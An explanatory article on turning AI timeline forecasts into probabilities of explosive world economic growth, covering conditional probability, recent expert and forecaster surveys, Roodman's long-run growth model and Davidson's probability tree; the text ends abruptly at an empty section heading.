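# From AI Timelines to the Odds of Explosive Economic Growth

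## How a forecast about AI becomes a forecast about growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of GDP across all countries. Economists mostly follow real growth, which is growth after removing inflation, because higher prices alone don't make people richer. In the richest economies, real output per person has grown fairly steadily since 1900, by about 2 percent a year. The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year because it also gains from population growth and from poorer countries catching up.

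Some researchers think that sufficiently capable AI could raise annual growth in gross world product (GWP) to 30 percent or more. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines "explosive growth" as GWP growth above 30 percent a year and asks how plausible it is by 2100. To estimate its probability, a forecaster needs an AI timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some stated level of capability, and a view of how AI at that level would affect output. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do virtually any cognitive task a human can.

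Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. An economy growing at a rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or about 35 years at 2 percent, 23 years at 3 percent and 2.6 years at 30 percent. Over 25 years, output roughly doubles at 3 percent growth and increases about 700-fold at 30 percent.

A single year of 30 percent growth is a far weaker claim than 25 such years, and it could even be a recovery from disaster. If a war cut world output by a quarter, a full recovery the next year would count as 33 percent growth, though output would only be back to its pre-war level. Metaculus avoids this problem in some questions related to *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) by requiring output to exceed its highest level from any previous year.

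### The formula

A conditional probability is the chance of an outcome assuming that something else happens, while an unconditional probability is the overall chance of the outcome, whether or not that other thing happens. Suppose an economist thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and that, if it does, there is a 40 percent chance of explosive growth by 2050. The 40 percent is a conditional probability. The unconditional probability of explosive growth by 2050 is 20 percent, plus the chance that AGI doesn't arrive by then and explosive growth happens anyway.

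Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, built a survey around this distinction. They asked people for their overall forecasts of US growth, then for their forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for the probability of each scenario. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents were warned that regulation, social norms or difficulty fitting AI into existing businesses could delay its use. They point out that any growth forecast of this kind is a joint forecast of AI capabilities and how fast those capabilities spread through the economy.

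With several possible arrival dates, the calculation becomes a sum:

P(G by T) = Σ P(A in t) × P(G by T | A in t) + P(no A by T) × P(G by T | no A by T)

G is the event that GWP growth reaches 30 percent, T is the horizon, and A is the arrival of the AI in question. The sum runs over the possible arrival dates t up to T, and the vertical bar means "given". For each date, the formula multiplies the probability that the AI arrives then by the chance that growth reaches 30 percent by the horizon given that arrival date. It adds up these products, then adds the chance that growth reaches 30 percent by the horizon without such AI. This is the law of total probability, which holds whatever anyone believes about AI, so all the disagreement is about the numbers that go in.

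The chance of explosive growth by 2050, given AGI in 2040, depends both on whether AGI would ever push growth to 30 percent and on whether ten years is long enough for it to do so.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. The AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027–2030, a 40 percent chance in 2031–2050, and a 20 percent chance in 2051–2100, which leaves a 20 percent chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Within each period, every year is equally likely. If the AI arrives, growth has a 40 percent chance of eventually reaching 30 percent, after a fixed lag. If the AI hasn't arrived by 2050, the chance of explosive growth by then is 0.5 percent, and if it hasn't arrived by 2100, the chance by then is 1 percent. In both cases this adds 0.2 percentage points to the total for that year.

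Take a lag of ten years. For explosive growth by 2050, the AI has to arrive by 2040. That covers all of the 20 percent for 2027–2030 and half of the 40 percent for 2031–2050, so 40 percent in total. Multiply by the 40 percent chance that growth follows, add 0.2, and the answer is 16.2 percent. For 2100 the AI has to arrive by 2090, which has a probability of 76 percent, and the answer is 30.6 percent. Other lags give these results:

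| Lag between arrival and 30 percent growth | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 32.2% |
| 5 years | 20.2% | 31.4% |
| 10 years | 16.2% | 30.6% |
| 20 years | 8.2% | 29.0% |

A twenty-year lag cuts the estimate for 2050 by two-thirds but the estimate for 2100 by only a tenth. Shifting the AI timeline also mainly affects the earlier estimate. With the same lag, moving 20 percentage points of probability from 2031–2050 to 2027–2030 doubles the 2050 estimate to 16.2 percent and leaves the 2100 estimate unchanged. Halving the 40 percent chance that explosive growth follows AGI roughly halves both estimates. The 2100 estimate therefore depends much more on what AGI would do once it came than on whether it comes in 2029 or 2039.

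There is no precedent for measuring the lag, but 65 forecasters on Metaculus had estimated it by October 2025. Their median was 3.4 years from AGI to the first year in which world real GDP is 25 percent above every previous year, with a range from 1.6 years before AGI to 13.7 years after it. The sample is small, and 25 percent is a slightly lower threshold than 30. In the example, a lag of 3.4 years gives a 21.5 percent probability of explosive growth by 2050, and a lag of 13.7 years gives 13.2 percent. The probability by 2100 falls only from 31.7 to 30.0 percent. The negative end of the range reflects the possibility that weaker AI might speed up the economy before AGI, which a fixed positive lag can't represent.

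Much of the disagreement about AI may be about this part of the formula. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, suspects that many people who worry little about AI now expect AGI very soon but expect it to transform the real world only in the distant future. She asks readers to imagine that AI automates all the intellectual work in fields like batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, and to estimate how many years of progress at the old human pace would then fit into a calendar year. On one view, AI first improves itself for some months and then delivers centuries' worth of technology in months or less. On a slower view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and power plants before the feedback starts, so the change takes years. Sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or expect AI merely to keep growth in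 the leading economies at 2 percent a little longer.

The formula represents the sceptics' position as a low chance that growth ever reaches 30 percent. Over a short horizon, a low chance and a long lag can produce the same forecast. A 40 percent chance with a twenty-year lag gives an 8.2 percent probability of such growth by 2050, and so does a 13.3 percent chance with no lag. By 2100, the probabilities are 29 percent in the first case and 11 percent in the second.

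### Where AI timelines stand in late 2026

Recent forecasts for very capable AI range from next year to the second half of the century. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, and some of it comes from people forecasting different things.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from the newest large expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75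 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction, also gave a probability of 80 percent and put the median date at 2047.

It is easy to read this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the 2050 is conditional. Multiplying through by 80 percent gives an overall chance of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the date at which AGI becomes more likely than not falls somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is approximate, because the product of two medians needn't be the median of the products.)

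Forecasting platforms give earlier dates. As of February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus averaged a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. That average draws on nearly 2,000 responses, and a system must meet four conditions to count as AGI. With a ten-year lag and everything else in the formula held fixed, the Metaculus timeline gives at least twice the chance of explosive growth by 2050 that the expert panel's timeline does, because more than half of its probability falls before 2040, compared with about a fifth of the panel's.

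In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) observed that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

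The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its dates within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could employ the best human researchers in the world. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group's earlier *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) stated a similar condition, that progress is as fast as is technically feasible. These forecasts are therefore conditional probabilities, and an overall figure would also have to account for cases where governments or companies slow things down.

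Other forecasters changed their estimates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a late-November conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50 percent, and Erdil puts it at around 20 percent. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

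In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's findings on the automation of AI research offer no evidence on whether automated AI researchers could quickly build systems that beat experts at everything else, a question that bears directly on growth. A shortage of data from other fields might hold them back. Tadepalli also questions how much AI speeds up work at AI companies. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said AI made their work up to 12 times faster, but when OpenAI researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the newest models, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

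That seems a good reason not to treat 2027 as settled, but it doesn't show that the expert panel's dates are right. The panel answered before the METR report, and similar panels have recently underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Timelines are also unstable. FutureSearch, which tracks named forecasters, found that most moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026, but that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

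Older surveys of AI timelines are now out of date. In the best known, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. The expert median had been 2061 in 2018 and 2059 in 2022, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Writers still quote the 2047 figure as the view of the field, although the survey is three years old and several generations of models have come out since.

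### When the definition already contains the growth

Cotra (2026) points out in *Six milestones for AI automation* that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can double or triple the median forecast. In a growth forecast, the timeline and the conditional probability must therefore concern the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers desk work, while the 2023 survey's definition covers every task, including physical ones. An economist's estimate of growth in a world where robots can do any job therefore can't be combined with the institute's dates without allowing extra time for the robots.

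"Transformative AI" is the term most likely to cause confusion. Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, an early and influential AI timeline, forecast when it would arrive. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra described it as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. The report measured that impact by growth in gross world product (GWP), which rose from about 0.1 percent a year to about 1 percent around the Industrial Revolution. The same tenfold acceleration would raise today's growth of 2–3 percent a year to 20–30 percent, which Cotra took as the mark of transformative AI.

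A date for transformative AI is thus already a date for extremely fast growth. Cotra gave transformative AI about a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying that by a 40 percent chance that advanced AI would cause explosive growth gives 20 percent, but this counts the same doubt twice, because Cotra's 50 percent already excludes worlds in which AI is advanced but growth stays ordinary. Some smaller adjustments are still fair. Growth of 20 percent can meet Cotra's definition but falls short of the 30 percent that counts as explosive. The definition also assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable, so a government ban could keep growth low even after transformative AI existed.

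Because of this definition, evidence about growth is also evidence about the AI timeline. Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, took up growth economics because strong grounds to expect growth of about 3 percent until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century. Those grounds would not rule out AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, since machines could outperform nearly every professional while the economy grew at 4 percent. So a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 does not imply a 40 percent chance of explosive growth.

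If AGI is defined strictly, AI that falls short of the definition could still cause explosive growth. The experts on the institute's panel gave AI, on average, a 35 percent chance of having an impact by 2040 on the scale of agriculture or greater, while their median answers imply about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't directly comparable, and the AGI question also requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists. Even so, some of these experts seem to expect enormous effects from systems that don't meet the definition. In the formula, any explosive growth from such systems before AGI arrives counts toward the chance of explosive growth "without such AI", so under a strict definition the 0.5 and 1 percent in the worked example could be much too low.

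## Growth odds from historical data alone

Some growth forecasts project past growth rates forward without using an AI timeline. Their odds of explosive growth by 2100 range from practically zero to more than 90 percent, mostly because they differ in how far back their data go and whether their equations allow the growth rate to keep rising.

### Forecasts from data since 1900

For a 2018 paper, the economist Peter Christensen and colleagues asked experts on economic growth for forecasts to 2100. Davidson reports that the mean forecast was for world output per person to grow 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Every expert thought average growth was at least 90 percent likely to stay below 5 percent a year.

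The survey is weak evidence about extreme outcomes. The experts saw growth data for 1900–2000 and answered a warm-up question about recent US growth, but nobody showed them the longer record or raised the possibility of advanced AI. On average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. The survey also had no questions about outcomes less likely than 10 percent, so an expert who thought explosive growth had a 9 percent chance could have given the same answers. Davidson doubts that any expert thought it that likely, because the answers fit normal distributions, which would put the chance far below 1 percent.

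Statistical models of the same period give similar central forecasts. Christensen's team fitted one to world output per person since 1900. Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson fitted a richer one to many countries at once, which allows poorer countries to catch up with the leaders. These are "low-frequency" models: they filter out business cycles and look for slower movements. Both treat long-run growth as

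g(t) = μ + u(t)

where g(t) is growth in year t, μ is a constant, and u(t) is a fluctuation that averages zero in the long run. Growth can stay above or below μ for a long time, but it always tends back towards it.

Both papers estimated average growth to 2100 at about 2 percent, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. With the survey's figures, growth of 30 percent is (30 − 2.1) / 1.1 = 25.4 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a result that extreme is below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

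That number is a poor estimate of the probability of explosive growth, partly because it concerns average growth over the whole period, while explosive growth needs only to begin before 2100. Eighty years at 2 percent followed by ten years at 30 percent average out at 4.8 percent a year. That is only 2.4 standard deviations above the survey's mean, and a normal distribution puts about 0.7 percent of its probability beyond that point. Explosive growth that began around 2090 would therefore conflict little with the experts' stated ranges.

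The larger problem is that the equation has no term that could make growth speed up permanently. As Davidson explains, it can produce explosive growth only if μ has been very high all along and the fluctuations have happened to hide this for a century. Even if fitted to data in which growth was plainly accelerating, the model would return a constant long-run rate. The near-zero odds therefore come from an assumption the modellers made before they looked at any data.

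The same assumption would have failed badly in the past. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compiled estimates of GWP going back to prehistory. In that series, output grew by an average of 0.17 percent a year between 1000 and 1700, and the averages for the seven individual centuries had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Output grew by 3.1 percent a year from 1913 to 2010. A forecaster in 1700 who assumed a constant mean would have put that rate about 19 standard deviations above it.

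A constant mean still describes growth in the richest economies since 1900 fairly well. Davidson suspects that a low-frequency model with an added acceleration term, fitted to the same data, would give explosive growth a higher but still small probability. Most standard economic models that project output to 2100 don't test whether growth could accelerate either, because they assume that technology in the leading economies improves at a constant rate. They typically project growth of 1 to 3 percent a year per person.

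### Roodman's model of the long run

David Roodman built his model at Open Philanthropy and fitted it to gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period, output rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only about five hundred years to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent.

Leaving out randomness, the equation is

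(dY/dt) / Y = sY^B + δ

The left side is the growth rate of output, Y. On the right, s reflects how much output people reinvest in the sources of further growth, and δ is a constant rate of decay or improvement. B determines how the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. The growth rate is constant if B is zero, but rises as the economy grows if B is positive, because a larger economy can support more people and more invention.

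Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.47. At the 2019 level of output, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7 percent a year. The next doubling would take eight years, the one after that five and a half, and the third a little under four. Because each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the last, infinitely many fit into about 25 years, and output in the smooth equation reaches infinity around 2045.

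Roodman's model adds a random shock at every moment, and the shock's typical size depends on the size of the economy. He adapted the mathematics from finance, where analysts use it to price options. Each run of the model is an alternative history, in which a plague or an early invention changes the economy's later course. In one of the twenty simulated histories in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), output explodes before 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE. The approach can also handle unevenly spaced data, which matters because the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine.

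Starting from 2019, Roodman's fitted model gives a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never explodes, although he had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The median explosion date is 2047. The 95 percent confidence range for that median is 16 years either side, and the spread of possible dates is wider.

Those dates are for infinite output. Davidson used the model to estimate when growth would first reach 30 percent, and found a 10 percent chance by 2034, a 50 percent chance by 2043 and a 90 percent chance by 2065. A rough check supports the median. Growth in the smooth equation passes 30 percent about seven years before the explosion, so an explosion in 2047 implies 30 percent growth in about 2040.

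Output can't become infinite. Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable. In a related simulation in which the economy uses up natural resources, output takes off and then collapses. Predicting infinite output is not enough reason to reject the model, since an equation can hold over a wide range and break down beyond it. But the 1 in 10⁶⁹ figure assumes that the equation is correct, so it is as poor a guide to the real odds as the 25 standard deviations were.

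The equation also fits some important periods poorly. Roodman refitted the model repeatedly, each time using only the data before a given date, and compared the next observation with the simulated paths. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, so the Industrial Revolution was more abrupt than the model predicts. Observations since 1990 have mostly been between the 20th and 30th percentiles. Growth has been about 3 percent, less than half what the equation gives.

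Such a large miss counts only mildly against the model because the model allows for large random swings. At the 2019 level of output, Roodman's estimates imply shocks with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points a year, but annual growth in the same series stayed between −1 and 7.3 percent from 1950 to 2019. Roodman acknowledges that the model may misjudge the amount of randomness, because its mathematics ties the size of the shocks to the strength of the trend.

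### The growth multiplier model

The gap between 7 percent and 3 percent greatly affects the dates. If the smooth equation restarts from growth of 3.5 percent, roughly the average of the past 20 years, the time until it reaches infinity doubles to about 53 years, and growth reaches 30 percent around 2065.

Davidson built a variant that starts from recent growth. In the original model, expected growth depends only on the size of the economy, so after a slow decade the forecast for the next one is still high. The variant adds serial correlation, so growth in one period tends to resemble growth in the period before. It multiplies the current growth rate by factors, called growth multipliers, sampled from past changes in the growth rate as the economy expanded.

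A simplified run shows how this works. In Roodman's series, output has doubled 15 times since about 4700 BCE. Dividing the growth rate during each doubling by the rate during the one before gives 14 multipliers. They range from 0.43, for the stagnant millennium after about 150 BCE, to 3.0, for the late nineteenth century. Their geometric mean is 1.35. Suppose growth is 3.5 percent in 2020 and the run happens to draw these five:

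| Multiplier drawn | New growth rate | Output has doubled again by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.2% | 2037 |
| 0.66 | 2.8% | 2062 |
| 1.8 | 5.0% | 2076 |
| 3.0 | 15% | 2081 |
| 2.5 | 37% | – |

Explosive growth begins in 2081. The order of the draws matters as much as their size. If 3.0, 2.5 and 1.2 had come first, growth would have passed 30 percent in 2030. If the first draw had been 0.43, growth would have dropped to 1.5 percent, and the economy would have needed 46 years to double and draw again. Because low draws can delay the next draw by decades, while high draws bring it within a few years, the distribution of dates for explosive growth has a very long late tail.

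Davidson's version gives a 10 percent chance of explosive growth by 2035, a 50 percent chance by 2082 and a 90 percent chance by 2870. Compared with the original model, the 10 percent date moves by one year, the median by 39 years and the 90 percent date by about eight centuries. The chance by 2100 falls from over 90 percent to somewhat over 50 percent.

Old data can also be given less weight, because the causes of growth may have changed. Davidson's preferred discount cuts an observation's weight by roughly a tenth for each doubling of output since then. If an observation from 2000 has a weight of 1, one from 1940 has 0.73, one from 1820 has 0.53 and one from 3000 BCE has 0.23. This discount moves the median to about 2090 and the 10 percent date to 2040.

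Davidson trusts this model more than the original as a projection from past data alone, but it still contains nothing about AI. Davidson suggests that someone who thinks AI won't affect growth for another three decades should move the median about 30 years later, to around 2110.

### How far to trust the ancient record

These forecasts depend on estimates of output for times when nobody measured it. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies a population of 4 million by $400 a person, an estimate of bare subsistence. Only a few estimates of income per person exist for the period between 1 CE and 1500, and Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption can be wrong. Europeans probably became richer after the Black Death, but average world income falls in this series.

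Errors of this kind barely change the dates. Roodman shifted every figure up or down by its estimated margin of error, which is around 100 percent for the oldest, and the median explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050. The median varies more, from 2041 to 2073, when the data include estimates back to a million years ago or use annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade. Growth was certainly far slower in ancient times than it is now, and any curve that rises at an accelerating rate from almost nothing to 3 percent will soon reach 30 percent.

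But the data may not show that kind of curve. Davidson accepts that the true growth rate could have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Davidson's report, proposes that growth rose in a single slow step between 1500 and 1900. He also argues that new ideas were not the main driver of growth before the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, there is no long acceleration to extrapolate. The high readings for 1820 to 1913 and the low ones since 1990 fit his view.

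The best evidence on the other side comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 compared Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. These regions had been cut off from one another for about 10,000 years. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with more people should have ended up with better technology, and by 1500 their ranking in technology matched their ranking in initial population exactly. With five regions, a perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 times. But there are other possible explanations, such as Eurasia also having more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

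Davidson thinks the feedback between people and ideas probably did play an important part. Davidson also tested how much the odds of explosive growth depend on the early data by refitting Roodman's model to series that start later and later. The chance of explosive growth by 2100 stays above 50 percent when the data start in 1300 or earlier, but not when they start in 1600. So the high odds don't depend on reliable figures for the Stone Age, but they do depend on some from before the period of Garfinkel's step.

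### Growth in jumps

Even if growth has risen in steps, another step could make it explosive. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that world output has passed through a series of growth modes, from foraging to farming to industry, each with a roughly constant growth rate. Hanson used the pattern of past transitions to forecast the next one and tentatively concluded that it would come by 2100, after which output would double every two weeks or less.

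Output that doubles every two weeks grows about 70-million-fold in a year. On this view, growth would pass the 30 percent threshold almost at once, so the odds depend entirely on when the next transition comes. The record offers little evidence about that timing, because it contains only two transitions in about 12,000 years. That rate, one every 6,000 years, implies only about a 1 percent chance of another between now and 2100. But the next transition looks almost due if we count doublings of output instead of years. In Roodman's series, output doubled about eight times between 10,000 BCE and 1700, and another seven and a half times by 2019.

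We have too few transitions to choose reliably between these clocks. Davidson treats Hanson's forecast as highly uncertain for this reason, but also argues that anyone who believes in past jumps needs a reason to rule out another. Few people in 1600 could have described the industrial economy, but that wasn't evidence that it wouldn't come.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

The most serious objection to extrapolating the long record is that growth seems to have stopped accelerating, and for a reason economists can identify. The richest economies have grown steadily instead of faster and faster. When Roodman fitted the model to income per person in France, every observation after 1870 fell below the predicted median. The change took longer to show up in world output because poorer countries were catching up.

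Davidson attributes this to the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that accompanied rising incomes from about 1880. Before then, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Afterwards, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population, which broke this feedback loop.

An early forecast of this kind failed for the same reason. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population data and predicted, apparently tongue in cheek, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, as Roodman notes, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

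Another possibility is that new ideas became harder to find. Davidson compared several growth models and found that, if population had kept rising with output, growth would have kept accelerating even with the steeply diminishing returns to research seen in the twentieth century. That favours the demographic explanation, although the result depends on the models. The demographic explanation doesn't fit easily with US data, since population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s while growth in output per person stayed fairly steady. Rising spending on research may have made up the difference, but it can't keep rising as a share of output forever.

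If the demographic explanation is right, the long record gives little support for explosive growth while people still do the work and the research. Growth would more likely slow as population growth does. Roodman's dates would become relevant again only if something restored the loop, such as AI that could do human work and whose supply grew with output. Davidson's overall estimate of about 30 percent by 2100 therefore depends heavily on whether such AI arrives in time.

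## Open Philanthropy's 2021 estimate, step by step

Davidson's 30 percent comes from a probability tree in Appendix G of his report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The tree branches first on whether AI that can replace human workers arrives in time, and then on what happens to growth in each case. He described it as a pragmatic guide built on vague concepts and difficult judgement calls, and warned that others might not find it useful. But he published every number in it, so anyone can change one and see how much it affects the estimate.

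### The event

Davidson's tree uses a narrower definition of explosive growth than his usual one: a period of more than ten years, beginning but not necessarily ending before 2100, in which GWP per person grows by more than 30 percent a year. The switch to output per person matters little, because world population grows by less than 1 percent a year. The length requirement matters more, because ten years of 30 percent growth would make the average person almost 14 times richer. That rules out a recovery from a war, but also a genuine boom that fades after five or six years.

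### When the AI arrives

Davidson chose the level of AI by first imagining "AI robots", each of which could replace one human worker at lower cost. Economists can easily include such machines in a growth model. He then looked for the lowest level of AI that would have a similar effect, and chose a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. A virtual worker has no body, but he believed it would quickly develop the robotics that explosive growth also needs. He called the choice of a virtual worker extremely rough and ready.

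The virtual worker has to arrive by 2080 to leave twenty years for growth to reach 30 percent. In the growth models Davidson studied, this could take a few decades even after AI robots exist, because people first have to build enough of them to add much to the human workforce. He thought a twenty-year lag was too cautious and expected growth to take off within years.

Removing the lag would raise the chance that the AI arrives in time by about six percentage points, and the final estimate by only three or four. Davidson's blog post *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) gives Cotra's probability of human-level AI as 70 percent by 2080 and 80 percent by 2100. Davidson's own estimate from historical analogies is 15 percent by 2080 and about 20 percent by 2100.

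Davidson put the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 at about 45 percent, which is a weighted average of three estimates:

| Evidence | Chance by 2080 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast from computing costs | 50% | 0.70 | 35 points |
| Survey of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 | 6.75 points |
| Historical analogies | 15% | 0.15 | 2.25 points |
| Total | | 1.00 | 44 points |

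Cotra estimated when the computing power needed to develop transformative AI would become affordable. Her best guess implied a 70 percent chance by 2080, and her low and high estimates were 40 and 90 percent. Davidson used 50 percent because he gave less weight to training methods that need less computing power, in which the system learns from tasks with quick feedback. He also suspected that explosive growth needs more capable AI than Cotra assumed, including human-level robotics. That fits poorly with the choice of a virtual worker, since he seems to have doubted that AI without a body would be enough. With Cotra's 70 percent in the table, the total would be 58 percent and the final estimate about 36 percent.

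The survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, was published in 2017. Some respondents gave dates for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and from their answers Davidson estimated a probability of about 60 percent by 2080. Others gave dates for machines that could do the same in every occupation. Their answers implied about 25 percent by 2075, which he extended to 30 percent by 2080. The 45 percent is the average of 60 and 30. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two questions ask for nearly the same date, and the 30-point gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

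Davidson drew on his earlier report for the historical analogies. That report compared the search for human-level AI with past technological developments, and its estimates of the probability of human-level AI by 2080 ranged from 4 to 30 percent.

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, so using her numbers here risks counting doubts about that effect twice. Davidson treated her forecast as one of human-level AI, which is defensible because she based it largely on estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain. If it were instead a forecast of growth, and Davidson's 50 percent were used without further discount, the final estimate would be a little over 40 percent.

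### What the AI does to growth

If the virtual worker arrives in time, Davidson thinks there is an 80 percent chance that such AI has a strong tendency to cause explosive growth. He started at 80 percent, the weight he gave to theories in which growth comes from deliberate research. With realistic numbers, these theories predict explosive growth once AI can replace workers. He raised the figure to 90 percent because several other kinds of growth model give the same result, then cut it back to 80 because all the models might fail in an economy where machines can do all the work. Most of the remaining 20 percent reflects that worry, and very little reflects any particular theory that predicts slower growth.

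The next input, a 25 percent chance that some unforeseen bottleneck keeps growth below 30 percent, is the least supported, and Davidson says he did very little research on it. Elsewhere in the report he lists possible bottlenecks, including regulation, the extraction and transport of materials, and the time that physical experiments take. Multiplying 80 percent by the remaining 75 percent gives a 60 percent chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives. Davidson would have said about 75 percent if he had estimated that probability directly, so he thought 60 percent might be too low. It isn't obvious which guess deserves more trust. Using 75 percent instead of 60 would raise the final estimate to 35 percent, while raising the chance of a bottleneck from 25 to 50 percent would lower it to 19 percent.

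A bottleneck could still allow growth much faster than today's. Davidson somewhat arbitrarily gives an 80 percent chance that any bottleneck takes hold only after growth has passed 5 percent. He points out that large countries have already grown faster than that. China's economy averaged about 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018.

He gives explosive growth a 2 percent chance if nobody develops a virtual worker. It could come from human minds running on computers, radical biotechnology, or something nobody has thought of. He also considers 5 to 10 percent reasonable, and using 10 percent would raise the final estimate by about four percentage points.

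Growth would more likely slow down. Davidson puts about 75 percent weight on theories in which ideas keep getting harder to find, so steady progress requires an ever-growing number of researchers. As population growth slows, the number of researchers grows more slowly too, which slows progress. He lowers the 75 percent to 65 percent because even weaker AI might speed up progress. If the virtual worker arrives but doesn't tend to cause explosive growth, he considers slowing growth and ordinary growth equally likely.

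### The four outcomes

The chance of explosive growth is

0.45 × 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.281

The first product covers the worlds with a virtual worker by 2080, and the second covers the worlds without one. The same method gives the other three outcomes:

| Outcome | Growth in GWP per person | Recomputed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive | Above 30% a year for more than 10 years | 28% | 30% |
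| Large increase | Above 5% a year for more than 20 years, but never explosive | 7% | 8% |
| Ordinary | Average of 1.5–5% a year | 25% | 25% |
| Slowing | Average below 1.5% a year | 40% | 40% |

The recomputed figures count a bottleneck that takes hold below 5 percent growth as ordinary growth. Davidson rounded his figures to one significant figure or the nearest 5 percent, so they add up to 103 percent. Rounding doesn't explain his 8 percent, but the one-point difference is too small to matter. For the case where the AI has no tendency to cause an explosion, he considered a 65 to 35 split between slowing and ordinary growth before settling on even odds. That split would make the last two figures 24 and 41 percent.

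The most likely outcome in the tree is that growth slows down, though readers usually remember the 30 percent chance of explosive growth. It assigns slightly lower odds to growth continuing near its recent pace, which most economic projections assume, than to explosive growth.

All four probabilities assume that civilisation doesn't collapse, so a forecaster who sees a 10 percent chance of collapse would lower the 28 percent to about 25. In a forum discussion of *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson told a reader that Appendix G leaves out collapse from any cause. He would count an AI-triggered upheaval that unexpectedly prevents growth as an unforeseen bottleneck.

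### 10 percent or 30 percent

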